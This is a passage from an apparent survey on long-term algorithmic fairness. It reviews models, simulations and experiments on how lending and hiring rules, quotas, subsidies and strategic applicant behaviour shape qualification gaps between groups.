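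Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge to the same reputation from any starting point. They assume that a difference in reputation never produces a larger difference in qualification. The example doesn't need an assumption this strict, since the gap would keep growing only if each point of difference in outcomes produced more than 3.7 points of difference in qualification. The plan could still fail if costs depended very steeply on reputation.

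The patronizing equilibrium does not arise here, for two reasons. Firms see how much each applicant has invested, so nobody gets a temporary job without investing, whereas employers in Coate and Loury's model see only a noisy score. The permanent market also continues to reward performance. A hiring process that cannot verify preparation, or an entry job that does not lead to permanent work, would lack one of these safeguards.

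As the groups' reputations converge, the parity rule constrains firms less, until they would satisfy it even if it weren't required. Hu and Chen therefore call the intervention temporary. But their proof that equality is stable relies on the rule. They also show that group-blind hiring does not necessarily make groups converge, so a shock after repeal could start a new gap. A regulator might do better to keep the rule, since it would place no burden on firms as long as the groups stayed equal.

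Whether the better-off group loses depends on the demand for skilled workers. Normally, the skilled wage falls as more workers perform well, so the better-off group loses when the other catches up. Hu and Chen prove that nobody ends up worse off if demand is unsaturated, meaning that firms want more skilled workers than they can find even at the highest wage they will pay. Under that condition, the rule brings in able people from the disadvantaged group who would otherwise have been shut out. The members of the better-off group who lose their places would not have made it into the permanent market anyway. The comparison covers only the final state and leaves out the temporary wages those people would have earned. Hu and Chen acknowledge that outcomes along the way may not meet any standard of fairness.

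### Changing what happens after a decision

A policymaker can also leave the threshold alone and change the consequences of a decision. Zhang (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, written with Anette Hosoi, models mortgage borrowers whose chance of paying on time depends on their past. An approved borrower who pays on time becomes more likely to do so again, by an amount k. One who pays late becomes less likely to, by c times k, where c is the severity of the penalty. Rejected applicants stay as they are. An approved borrower with repayment chance p can therefore expect a change of

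k [p − c (1 − p)],

which is positive only if p is above c / (1 + c). At c = 2, borrowers need a 67% chance of paying on time to benefit from a loan on average. At c = 1, they need only 50%.

The groups face the same k and c but start with different repayment chances. A shared threshold above the break-even point cannot narrow the gap, because the better-off group has more people above that threshold and they gain more. A lower threshold may narrow the gap, but only by approving people the loan is expected to harm. Zhang concludes that changing the threshold alone either perpetuates the inequality or hurts the better-off group without helping the other.

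Reducing c, which Zhang calls a structural intervention, moves the break-even point itself. Lenders could, for instance, report a single late payment less harshly or offer forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments in hard times. Zhang simulated 20 rounds with 1,000 people from two groups whose average repayment chances began at 33% and 27%. The policymaker could change only the threshold, reduce the penalty for everyone, or reduce it twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone.

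A policymaker who cared mostly about overall repayment did best with the targeted reduction, especially if it was large. One who cared mostly about equality could often achieve it by changing the threshold alone, though this harmed the better-off group. Zhang sees this as a reason not to make equality the only goal. When both groups started at fairly high and similar levels, a reduction for everyone was often best.

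Zhang also applied the model to predicted repayment chances for Black and White mortgage applicants in Massachusetts in 2021. When c was below 1, both groups approached full repayment without help. When c was above 1 and the penalty could be reduced a lot, reducing it for everyone worked best. These results are more of an illustration than a forecast, because the predictions came from only four features of each loan and every borrower in the model is reconsidered in every round.

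People who become certain to repay in this model stay that way even if the old penalty returns, because they never pay late again, but others may slip back. The model leaves out costs to lenders and taxpayers, and it assumes that a milder penalty doesn't change people's reasons for becoming able to repay. That last assumption is crucial because, in the imitation model, the gap vanished when default hurt borrowers enough, but part of it remained when an unqualified person gained as much from a loan as a qualified one. Forbearance that helps people through bad luck could therefore preserve a gap if it also made default look painless.

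### Different rewards for different groups

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, treat the value of acceptance, which they call the stakes, as something the institution can choose. They address a well-known problem: equalized odds and predictive parity conflict whenever groups' qualification rates differ. Predictive parity requires that accepted people be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to. If 10% of one group and 70% of the other are qualified, the shared threshold of 0.20 satisfies equalized odds, but 43% of the people it accepts from the first group are qualified, compared with 94% from the second.

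The conflict disappears if the groups become equally qualified, which the institution can achieve by adjusting the stakes. It first equalizes TPR and FPR across groups, making some decisions partly at random if necessary. It then sets each group's stakes w so that the same share of each group, G(w × (TPR − FPR)), finds qualifying worthwhile.

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the costs of qualifying are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. (Someone with a negative cost would qualify without any reward.) Without incentives, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second qualify. If acceptance gives the second group an incentive of 1 and the first group none, both reach 50%. Larger incentives for both groups could also equalize their rates, but the second group's must always be greater by 1. If TPR − FPR is 0.5, acceptance has to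 be worth 2 more to members of the second group than to members of the first.

Equal stakes can equalize qualification rates only if the two groups' cost distributions cross, so that some incentive persuades the same share of each group. If they cross only at a negative value, the institution would have to penalize qualifying. In one such example, both groups end up at 16%, although half of one group and 84% of the other would have qualified with no incentive. Penn and Patty point out that income-scaled fines and means-tested benefits already attach different consequences to identical decisions, but they do not recommend a remedy.

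Structurally identical groups don't need different stakes to reach equal qualification, since equal error rates and equal stakes already produce it. But raising the stakes for one group could still free it from the trap that separate thresholds create. In the earlier example, one group was stuck at 10% while an identical one stood at 70%. The first group's incentive was 0.44, and its middle 60% needed 0.5, so making acceptance worth 13% more to that group would be enough. If its members knew about the bonus in time to respond, 70% would qualify, the institution would lower its threshold, and the bonus could end after one round.

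The gain would not last in Penn and Patty's own example, because the second group's costs really are higher and its qualification rate depends only on the stakes it currently faces. If both groups went back to the same stakes, the gap would return. Unequal rewards can therefore be temporary if they correct a bad equilibrium, but not if they compensate for a permanent difference in costs.

### Policies learned by trial

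All these remedies require the planner to know how people respond. A program can instead find a good policy by trying decisions and observing the results, a method called reinforcement learning. Raab and Liu studied this problem with Tongxin Yin and Mingyan Liu in the 2023 paper *Long-term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, which Penn and Patty cite among studies of how interventions affect future disparities.

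*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated population because trying out harmful policies on real borrowers would be unethical and probably illegal. The population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US census data. Each person has a fixed chance of default that the lender never sees. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, while people who default or don't get a loan keep the same wealth. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received more approvals, so a group that the lender keeps rejecting gradually stops applying.

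The lender trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decisions each and then operated for 3,000 more. Palit and colleagues compared an ordinary learning program with one that accounts for how its policy changes who applies. The table shows the second program's results, averaged over ten runs, with wealth in the simulation's own units.

| What the lender pursues besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
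|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Equal approval of creditworthy men and women | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Greater wealth for the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.1 |
| Equal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.0 |

Requiring the lender to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates made almost no difference to the wealth gap. The lender met this requirement early, and it had no further effect on decisions. Men were wealthier to begin with and applied more, so they ended up with four times as many loans per person. By the end, the lender was reaching only 1.8% of women per episode. Penalizing the wealth gap itself nearly eliminated it, and almost everyone received a loan at some point, but the lender's profit fell by about a third. When the lender instead tried to raise the poorer group's wealth, women gained ten times as much as men, and a large gap opened in their favor.

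The ordinary program did much worse. For most objectives it learned to approve nearly everyone and earned about 1.1 million. When it had to equalize wealth, it earned 0.4 million and left a gap of 745.

Equality in this simulation lasts only as long as the lender keeps pursuing it. Wealthier groups apply more often, which widens the gap again, and the weight the successful program put on the wealth gap kept changing throughout the 3,000 episodes. This continued effort may be necessary partly because Palit and colleagues hold each person's chance of default fixed. Loans can make people richer but not more creditworthy, so the experiment concerns a gap in wealth rather than qualification. If wealth also improved people's chances of repaying, part of the gain might last without the lender's continued effort.

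*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a model of lending in which each person has a score, and a higher score means a better chance of repaying. Repayment raises the score and default lowers it. The lender must keep the difference between two groups' average scores within a limit α. The price of fairness is the share of profit the lender loses to this requirement in the worst case.

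Over a single round, that price approaches 100% as α approaches zero, even if the groups' score distributions are almost identical. This can happen, for example, when the few profitable applicants all belong to one group, so lending to them would make the groups' averages diverge. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple investment policies achieve a low price over many rounds. These policies favour people whose scores are likely to improve, including some who are not yet profitable.

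Suppose a lender gains 1 from a repayment and loses 4 from a default, and a borrower's score rises one step after a repayment and falls one step after a default. The lender breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, but scores rise on average for anyone above 50%. When a borrower has a 70% chance, the lender loses an average of 0.5 per loan and the score rises by an average of 0.4 steps. If each step adds ten percentage points to the chance of repaying, about five loans bring the borrower to 90%, where the lender earns an average of 0.5 per loan. Over 100 loans, the lender loses about 2.5 on the first five and earns about 47.5 on the rest.

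The gain then outlasts the requirement, because even a lender that cared only about profit would keep lending to people whose scores had improved this much. But if those borrowers can take their better scores to a competitor, the lender that invested in them bears the early losses alone and can miss out on the later profit. It would have little reason to invest unless a regulator imposed the same requirement on the whole market or shared the cost.

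## What experiments and data show

The models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about how people respond to decisions. Laboratory experiments can test some of these assumptions, because the experimenter sets everyone's costs and rewards and can make two groups identical except for a label. Field studies cover real workers and students, but the groups may differ in unknown ways, and the studies usually capture only one step of the loop.

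### Do identical groups drift apart?

In Coate and Loury's model, identical groups can end up with different qualification rates, but they don't have to. To test whether they do, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, had participants play employers and workers. Each worker was green or purple, and colour had no effect on costs or rewards.

Workers decided whether to invest in becoming qualified, at a random cost spread evenly between 0 and 100. Employers saw each worker's colour and a signal, which was good for 75% of qualified workers and 25% of unqualified ones. A job was worth 150 to the worker. If employers hire everyone with a good signal, investing raises a worker's expected earnings by 150 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 75, so the 75% of workers whose cost is below 75 should invest. If employers expect nobody to invest, they hire nobody, so nobody has a reason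 to invest. In theory, 75% of one colour could invest and none of the other.

This did not happen when employers considered one applicant at a time. Roland Fryer, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had also found hardly any systematic discrimination in a 2005 classroom experiment.

The groups did separate when a green and a purple worker competed for the same job. An employer has to choose even if both signals are good, and will pick the colour that has invested slightly more often. Suppose green wins all these ties and 75% of green workers invest. A purple worker with a good signal gets the job only if the green worker has a bad one, which happens 37.5% of the time. Investing is worth only 28 to purple workers, so 28% of them invest. At that rate, a purple worker with a good signal has a 54% chance of being qualified, but employers need 60% to profit from hiring. The theory therefore predicts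 that purple workers eventually stop investing.

In the experiment, workers kept investing at a fairly high rate. A substantial minority of employers ignored colour even when this cost them money, and the others used it mainly to break ties. The published version, *Discrimination in the labour market* (2017), also reports systematic discrimination only when workers compete. Identical groups may therefore be more likely to diverge in qualification when an employer fills one vacancy from a ranked list than when a bank lends to everyone above a threshold.

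### Does a gap outlast its cause?

In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) deliberately created a gap and then removed its cause. Their 268 participants, in 15 sessions at the University of California, Irvine, played firms and workers. The worker decided whether to invest while the firm, seeing only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. Hiring paid off if the worker was at least two-thirds likely to have invested, and investing paid off if the firm was at least two-thirds likely to hire. Everyone could see how often workers of each colour had invested and been hired in all earlier rounds.

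For the first ten rounds, investing cost green workers 200 tokens. It cost purple workers 600, which was too much to be worthwhile. The purple workers' cost then fell to 200, making the groups identical. After ten rounds at equal cost, firms began to receive a subsidy for hiring purple workers. The size and duration of the subsidy varied between sessions, and the last ten rounds had none. The table shows the shares of green and purple workers who invested.

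| Subsidy | Equal costs, before subsidy (green, purple) | During subsidy | After subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 86%, 50% | 76%, 65% | 80%, 48% |
| 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 89%, 58% | 78%, 69% | 83%, 59% |
| 200 tokens for 20 rounds | 83%, 75% | 74%, 88% | 80%, 67% |

Equal costs narrowed the gap but did not close it. The ten-round subsidies narrowed it further, but most of the gap came back when the subsidies ended, even with the 900-token subsidy, which made hiring a purple worker profitable whether or not the worker had invested.

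Firms' beliefs help explain the relapse. With the 200-token subsidy for ten rounds, firms hired 70% of the purple workers they met, but judging by their reported beliefs, they would have hired only 42% without it. The figures were 86% and 47% with the 900-token subsidy, and 85% and 67% with the 20-round subsidy.

The public record may have helped the gap persist. It included the rounds in which investing was too expensive for purple workers, so when the three subsidies ended, it showed them investing about 41%, 47% and 64% of the time, all below the two-thirds that firms needed. An institution that trains its classifier on all its past cases could underestimate a recently improved group in the same way.

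Dianat and colleagues conclude that such policies must be large and long-lasting, but their evidence on duration is weak. In the sessions with the 20-round subsidy, the gap in investment was 8 points before the subsidy and 13 points after. The gap in hiring narrowed from 20 points to 8, but only because firms hired fewer green workers, while the share of purple workers they hired stayed at 63%.

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) left out three sessions in which no clear hiring gap had appeared at equal costs. In the remaining sessions with the long subsidy, firms hired purple workers 9 percentage points more often after the subsidy than before it, a difference that could be due to chance.

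The 900-token subsidy failed, which is evidence against short, drastic interventions as a general remedy. Baek and Makhdoumi recommended such interventions for a different problem, in which employers judge a group poorly because they have hired few of its members.

### Does a quota discourage people from qualifying?

Dianat and colleagues' game cannot produce a patronizing equilibrium, because workers gain most from investing when they are sure to get the job. *Experimenting with affirmative action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested Coate and Loury's model more directly, with participants as workers and a computer making the employers' decisions. The experiment easily reproduced most features of the case in which a quota closes the gap. In the patronizing case, participants invested more than the theory predicts. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*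 (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) attributes this to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that are certain.

Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, used a similar design with 90 students at Deakin University in Melbourne. They added a case in which theory predicts that the quota will widen the gap, and they later removed the quota. The students played workers from the disadvantaged group and took a test whose result could be a pass, a fail or unclear. The better job paid 100 points more than the ordinary one, and the cost of investing varied from 0 to 100 points. There were ten rounds before the quota, 15 with it and ten afterwards. The table shows the share who invested, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

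| Predicted effect of the quota | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the gap | 45% (10%) | 51% (40%) | 48% (40%) |
| Narrows the gap while it lasts | 41% (10%) | 36% (20%) | 31% (10%) |
| Widens the gap while it lasts | 59% (40%) | 46% (20%) | 48% (40%) |

Participants invested more than predicted in every case. In the first row, 45% invested before the quota, although the computer kept treating the group as if only 10% did. The computer treated the other group leniently because 40% of that group was qualified. Employers who updated their beliefs would therefore have abandoned the stereotype without a quota.

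The quota's effect is harder to judge because investment usually rose when the rules changed and then drifted down. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that people may try harder just because something is changing. Their regressions account for these trends by estimating what would have happened if the previous rules had continued. The estimates match four of the theory's six predictions about introducing or removing the quota.

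The regressions do not show the predicted discouragement in the case where the quota should widen the gap. The fall from 59% to 46% in the table looks like discouragement, but in the regressions the downward trend accounts for it. In the case where the quota should narrow the gap temporarily, the theory predicts that investment falls when the quota is removed, but the regression estimates show that it rose for a while.

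### Do real workers and students respond to how they are treated?

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. A computer program assigned their shifts, so their pairing with managers was close to random. The managers took an implicit association test, which used reaction times to measure how strongly they associated North African names with poor work.

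On days when their manager was more biased, minority cashiers were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and were less likely to stay after their shifts. These effects cost them about 2.5% of their pay. Majority cashiers did not show the same decline, so the biased managers were not simply worse at managing everyone.

In Glover and colleagues' study, biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers, which led the cashiers to put in less effort. There was little sign that the managers treated them with open hostility. Minority cashiers served about 9% more customers than majority cashiers when they worked with unbiased managers, but only 2% more on average, which was not a statistically significant difference. This is consistent with the firm setting a higher hiring standard for minority applicants because biased managers lowered minority cashiers' measured performance.

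The study isolates how managers affect the effort of people who already have the job. It does not measure whether people acquire skills. If biased managers caused a cashier to learn less, the cashier would perform worse on every shift, and comparing one day with another would not reveal it.

Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, measured preparation directly. They paid students based on their relative performance on a mathematics exam and tracked how much they studied on a website. Preferential treatment raised study effort and exam performance for most of the disadvantaged students it targeted, but performance fell among the most able of them. This fits the hump-shaped incentive in Coate and Loury's model. Help may bring a reward within reach of most students while letting the most able win it with less work. The experiment does not test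 the rest of the loop, in which the institution revises its standard after seeing the results.

### How far one shared classifier describes hiring

A pymetrics client uses the same classifier to assess all applicants for a position, but different employers seldom share a classifier. Of the 555 models that assessed applicants, Bommasani and colleagues found that only 42 were used by more than one employer.

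The models still tend to give the same applicant the same result. Twelve of the games are common to all positions, and the company reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

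Some of this agreement would arise under any screening method, because some applicants are better suited to many jobs than others. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US firms and found that the firms' decisions were nearly independent. However, the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the comparison does not show how much agreement human screening of real applicants would produce.

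Agreement between classifiers can affect the incentive to qualify. In the earlier trap, a group stayed at a qualification rate of 10% because its incentive was 0.44 and most of those who could qualify needed an incentive of 0.5. Suppose each person applies to two employers with the same threshold and needs only one acceptance. If the employers share a classifier and a score, the second application does not change the incentive. If their scores are independent given qualification, a qualified person has a 71% chance of at least one acceptance and an unqualified person has a 4% chance. The incentive then rises to 0.67, and the group escapes the trap.

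Multiple applications are uncommon in the pymetrics data, where people applied to an average of 1.24 positions. The data show how the institution makes decisions, but not whether applicants prepared differently because an algorithm would judge them or whether rejection discouraged them from gaining skills.

### A gap that closed

US women trailed men in bachelor's degrees in 1967 but had slightly overtaken them by 2015. Mouzannar and colleagues cite this as an example of gradual change and mention that others have attributed it to Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, and to the removal of quotas that had held disadvantaged groups back.

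Several models could explain the change. If people weigh costs against rewards, a gap between identical groups should close once colleges hold both to the same standard. But the gap could also have closed because women's costs of attending college or rewards for a degree changed relative to men's, which these models leave out.

Under the imitation model, a shared rule would have kept the odds ratio at its 1967 value of about 1.7 in men's favour, but by 2015 it had fallen slightly below 1. This example does not refute the model either, because men and women do not form separate communities whose members copy only each other, and colleges did not apply one rule to both throughout the period.

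Having a degree is also a rough measure of qualification, because it reflects a college's decision to admit someone as well as that person's preparation. The figures cover all adults over 25, including many who left education decades earlier, so they lag behind changes among new graduates.

### Results that rest on simulation

Several results come from simulation alone. They include the effects of separate classifiers and fairness rules on repayment gaps in the credit-score simulations, Montaseri and Gohari's count of how often a moderate penalty widened a gap, and the profits and wealth gaps that Palit and colleagues report. They also include the sizes of the gaps in Raab and Liu's simulated region and the speed at which feedback control closes them.

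Raab and Liu prove their main result about imitation, so it does not depend on a simulation. But none of the experiments described here tests whether people copy successful members of their own community when deciding whether to qualify.

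## Which assumptions the results depend on

The table compares the mechanisms that can keep two groups unequal when they have the same abilities, costs and rewards. The last column gives a change that removes the gap in the worked examples, though not necessarily in every case.

| Mechanism | Does the rule see group membership? | Does behaviour depend on the group's past? | What creates the first difference? | What would remove the gap? |
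|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming belief | Yes | No | Old prejudice or an unequal start | One threshold for both groups |
| Imitation within communities | No | Yes | An unequal start | Contact between communities |
| One classifier for groups with different evidence | No | No | A small difference in rates or group size | A separate classifier for each group |
| Chance plus an advantage for the leading group | No | Yes | Chance | Ending the advantage |
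| Learning from past hires | Yes | No | More early data on one group | One round of hiring above the tipping point |
| Mistaken belief about ability | Yes | No | The mistake | Correcting it |
| Peers who make qualifying cheaper | No | Yes | Almost any small difference | More friendships across groups |
| Equal acceptance rates | Yes | No | An unequal start | A less demanding target |
| Acceptance that itself changes qualification | No | Yes | An unequal start | Equal acceptance at the better-off group's rate |

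Some of these remedies conflict. A shared threshold breaks a self-confirming belief but preserves a gap that comes from imitation. Equal acceptance rates can create a gap or close one, so a regulator has to know which mechanism applies. Relaxing several simplifying assumptions that the models share can also narrow a gap, widen it, or change who is worse off.

### Contact between communities

Raab and Liu call the strict isolation of communities the "most tenuous assumption" of their imitation model. They conjecture that even fairly weak exchange between communities would equalize qualification rates under a shared threshold.

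A simple extension of the model supports them. Suppose people imitate their neighbours as before, and then a share m of each community copies people drawn at random from the whole population. If imitation alone would bring a community to rate r and the population average to R, the community's next rate is

s′ = (1 − m) r + m R.

Once the average has settled, imitation no longer changes any community's rate, so only the exchange narrows the gap, multiplying it by 1 − m each round. With 1% exchange, the gap halves in about 69 rounds, as it did when 1% of residents made up their own minds. Towns at 63% and 22% would then be about 20 points apart instead of 41. With 10% exchange, the gap halves in less than seven rounds.

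This result does not depend on the payoffs. Imitation under a shared threshold leaves the odds ratio between two towns unchanged, and exchange pulls both towns toward the average, which always lowers the ratio. The argument proves the conjecture for this form of exchange.

Demographic parity is harder to overcome. In Raab and Liu's simulated region, it multiplies a small gap between two equal towns by about 1.9 each round, so exchange would have to reach about 46% per round to stop the gap from growing.

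Exchange also cannot prevent chance from opening new gaps. Suppose each town has 1,000 residents and all of them choose again each round. The typical gap from chance alone would be about 15 points with 1% exchange and about 5 points with 10%, and either town could be ahead. Pokharel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their college model, where equality is never a final state because unfairness can always reappear.

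When employers hold self-confirming beliefs about a group, contact between groups may not end those beliefs until it passes a threshold. *Statistical Discrimination with Peer Effects* (Chaudhuri and Sethi, 2008) adds peer effects to a model of hiring, so that people acquire skills more easily if their acquaintances have them. Once segregation falls below some level, negative stereotypes can no longer sustain themselves, and skill levels can jump up or down. An earlier version, *Statistical Discrimination with Neighborhood Effects* (2003), adds that while stereotypes persist, integration raises skills in the disadvantaged group and lowers them in the other.

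In the 10%/70% example, mixing the groups socially can move both to 70% or both to 10%. Suppose the middle 60% of each group face a cost of qualifying equal to 0.82 minus the share of their acquaintances who are qualified, and employers keep separate thresholds for each group. The rates stay at 10% and 70% if people know only their own group, or if they draw half their acquaintances from the whole population and the rest from their own group. If everyone's acquaintances are a cross-section of the population and the groups are equal in size, 40% of acquaintances are qualified. The cost then falls to 0.42, below the less qualified group's incentive of 0.44, and both groups end up at 70%. But if the less qualified group makes up 90% of the population, only 16% of acquaintances are qualified. The cost is then 0.66, slightly above the more qualified group's incentive of 0.64, and both groups end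 up at 10%.

### Institutions that anticipate responses

A myopic institution adjusts its threshold to the people it has just seen, while one with foresight chooses a threshold by predicting who will qualify in response. If people know the threshold before they decide whether to qualify, foresight can remove a self-confirming belief. In the 10%/70% example, an institution with foresight would see that a threshold of −0.42 leads 70% of either group to qualify and earns it 0.56 per applicant, so it would have no reason to keep one group at a threshold of 1.10, where it earns 0.03.

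If people decide whether to qualify by weighing the reward against their costs, their group's current qualification rate does not affect how they will respond to a new rule. A far-sighted institution therefore faces the same problem with structurally identical groups, and it will choose the same rule for both unless two rules are tied for best. This holds only if the institution is large enough to control the incentive, which one employer among many is not.

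In *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024) study employers who anticipate workers' responses in Coate and Loury's model. They prove that, under additional assumptions about the market, these employers earn more and their policies improve skills and equity. But in their simulations of a fuller labour market, workers as a whole end up worse off, and disparities can remain.

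In the running example, a far-sighted institution can raise skills and still hurt workers. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a myopic institution settles at a threshold of about −0.33, and 66% of people qualify. A far-sighted one prefers a threshold of about −0.12, which raises the rate to 68%. But the chance of acceptance falls from 91% to 87% for qualified people and from 25% to 19% for unqualified people.

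Foresight can also help in the imitation model, even under a shared threshold. In the simulated region, the bank normally lowers its threshold as applicants improve, which stops the improvement. If it kept the threshold at 0.5, the odds of qualification in every town would grow by a factor of 1.84 each round. Towns that started at 60% and 20% would be above 99% after ten rounds. The bank would then earn about 0.69 per applicant, compared with 0.29 in the myopic equilibrium. But the odds ratio between the towns would still be six, so a return to myopic lending would eventually bring back the old gap.

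When groups show their qualification differently, a far-sighted decision-maker may preserve the gap. In the example with salaried and gig workers, the bank earned slightly more with either group's line than with the line halfway between them, even after people had responded. A far-sighted bank restricted to one line would therefore choose an unequal outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) describes a similar obstacle in hiring, where employers who can adjust only a single threshold cannot treat two groups equally, but a policy with more parts may allow it.

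A far-sighted institution may even want fewer people to qualify, depending on its goal. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) prove that the best rule always uses a threshold, but sometimes rewards scores below it instead of above it. In their example, acceptance is worth 4, and 16% of people would qualify without any reward. The most accurate rule that accepts scores above a threshold leads 91% to qualify and classifies 85% of people correctly. A rule that accepts only very low scores leads 7% to qualify and classifies 87% correctly. It is more accurate because almost everyone is unqualified and the institution rejects almost everyone.

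Accuracy counts the correct rejection of an unqualified person as a success, so an institution that pursues it can gain by discouraging people. In the running example, the institution gets nothing from a rejection, and Penn and Patty's conditions imply that such an institution would never choose the perverse rule. When right and wrong acceptances have equal weight, a myopic institution chooses the same threshold whether it maximizes profit or accuracy, so this distinction matters only if the institution has foresight.

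An accuracy-seeking institution could encourage one group and discourage another, but only if the groups differ in their costs or scores. Foresight can therefore create a gap between groups that differ slightly, even though it removes the belief trap between identical groups.

### Seeing outcomes only for accepted people

Most of the models set aside the problem that a lender finds out whether people repay only if it accepted them. Accepted people are not typical of their group. In the 10%/70% example, only 10% of the less qualified group is qualified, but 74% of the people accepted from that group are.

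If the institution mistakenly took 74% as the rate for the whole group when retraining, it would lower its threshold to −0.53, and the share of the group that qualifies would rise from 10% to 70%. If it repeated the mistake, it would estimate a rate of 87% and lower the threshold to −0.96. The incentive would then fall just below 0.5, and the share that qualifies would drop back to 10%, so the gap between the groups would swing instead of staying stable.

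More often, missing outcomes let an error persist. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted people can take a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would produce. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay. A feature is low for 90% of applicants and high for 10%, and the model can give it zero or positive weight. Complete data would lead the model to give it zero weight, but if the starting weight is positive, the lender accepts only the 10%. All of them repay, which seems to confirm that the feature matters, so retraining raises its weight to the maximum. The lender keeps rejecting the other 90%, even though its records contain no mistakes.

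The remedy uses what the lender knows about rejected applicants. For each one, it sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment and trains the model to do well in the worst case between those limits. The bound on how far one retraining can stray from the result with complete data is proportional to the share of applicants rejected times the gap between the limits. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and the limits are 0.2 apart, that product is 0.08, and halving either number halves the bound. In simulated lending, this method came close to retraining with every outcome visible, but it works only if the true chances lie within the limits.

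Selective observation can also disadvantage a minority that differs from the majority only in size. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that each hire one worker and share their records of past hires. Firms estimate separately for each group how a worker's characteristics predict skill. If early hires happen to make the minority look less skilled than it is, firms rarely hire from it again and so rarely collect the data that would correct the error.

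When the groups are the same size, such errors correct themselves, and the average loss per hire shrinks toward zero. When the sizes differ, Komiyama and Noda prove that the expected loss per hire does not vanish. The larger group is more likely to include an outstanding candidate. If nine of ten applicants come from the majority and predicted skill is normally distributed, the best of the nine is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and an underestimated minority applicant would seldom be rated higher.

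A temporary subsidy solves the problem in this model. The subsidy ends once firms have enough data that the natural variety among applicants keeps firms hiring from both groups, so the total cost barely grows with the number of hires. Komiyama and Noda are less sure about the Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview at least one minority finalist. The rule gives minority applicants a chance to correct a low estimate, but it can take interview places from skilled majority applicants, so they favour using it only temporarily.

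Both papers prove that missing outcomes strengthen the institution's errors. However, workers in Komiyama and Noda's model cannot change their skills, and the lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' example makes its mistake even though nobody responds to it. A gap in qualification would follow only if rejected people then saw less reason to qualify. If firms knew that the same evidence meant the same thing in both groups, they could pool their records, and the minority's small numbers would no longer matter.

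### Gaming the score

So far, the only way to get a better score has been to qualify. People may also be able to manipulate it, for example by misreporting their income. Someone then qualifies only if that beats both doing nothing and gaming. If gaming costs g and gives an acceptance rate of GPR, qualifying beats gaming when

w × (TPR − GPR) > C − g.

Suppose that in the 10%/70% example people can spend 0.15 to raise their average score from −1 to 0 without becoming qualified. At the better-off group's threshold of −0.42, gaming gives a 66% chance of acceptance. The middle 60% gain more from this than from spending 0.5 to qualify, so the group's qualification rate drops to 10%. A myopic institution reacts with a very strict threshold, which ends the gaming but gives people almost no reason to qualify. The group then settles at 10%, the other group's rate, so gaming removes the gap by eliminating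 the better outcome.

This result changes if the institution has foresight. At a threshold of 0.1, gaming succeeds only 46% of the time, and the middle 60% prefer to qualify. An institution that keeps both groups at that threshold gets 70% of each to qualify and earns 0.43 per applicant, even though the remaining 30% game the score.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where manipulation is easier but improvement raises scores more. Firms that anticipate both responses set stricter thresholds, which encourage unqualified people to improve. In simulations based on credit-score statistics, when firms ignored strategic behaviour, fairness rules could equalize acceptance rates while weakening the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. Firms that anticipated strategic behaviour could satisfy the same rules and preserve or strengthen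 that incentive.

Besides setting stricter thresholds, lenders can get better at detecting faking or tell rejected applicants how they could qualify. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* models many lenders and applicants who copy whatever works. Better detection reduces the burden that strict lenders place on honest applicants and can lead people to improve. If detection is imperfect, advice to rejected applicants can also produce high rates of improvement. Faster retraining raises the chance of an outcome in which most unqualified applicants fake. When strict lenders offer advice, the system can cycle, with more faking whenever lenders relax their standards and more improvement whenever they tighten them.

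Penn and Patty find that rejecting only a middle band of scores can reduce cheating. In one of their examples, cheating costs 40% as much as qualifying and produces nearly the same scores. Under the best ordinary threshold, 65% of people qualify and 35% cheat. Rejecting only the middle band reduces cheating to 21%, while 63% still qualify and accuracy improves slightly. People have less reason to cheat because a very low score also gets them accepted.

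These studies show that gaming can weaken incentives to qualify, but none shows that it makes gaps between identical groups last longer. In the example above, gaming closes the gap by leaving both groups at the lower qualification rate.

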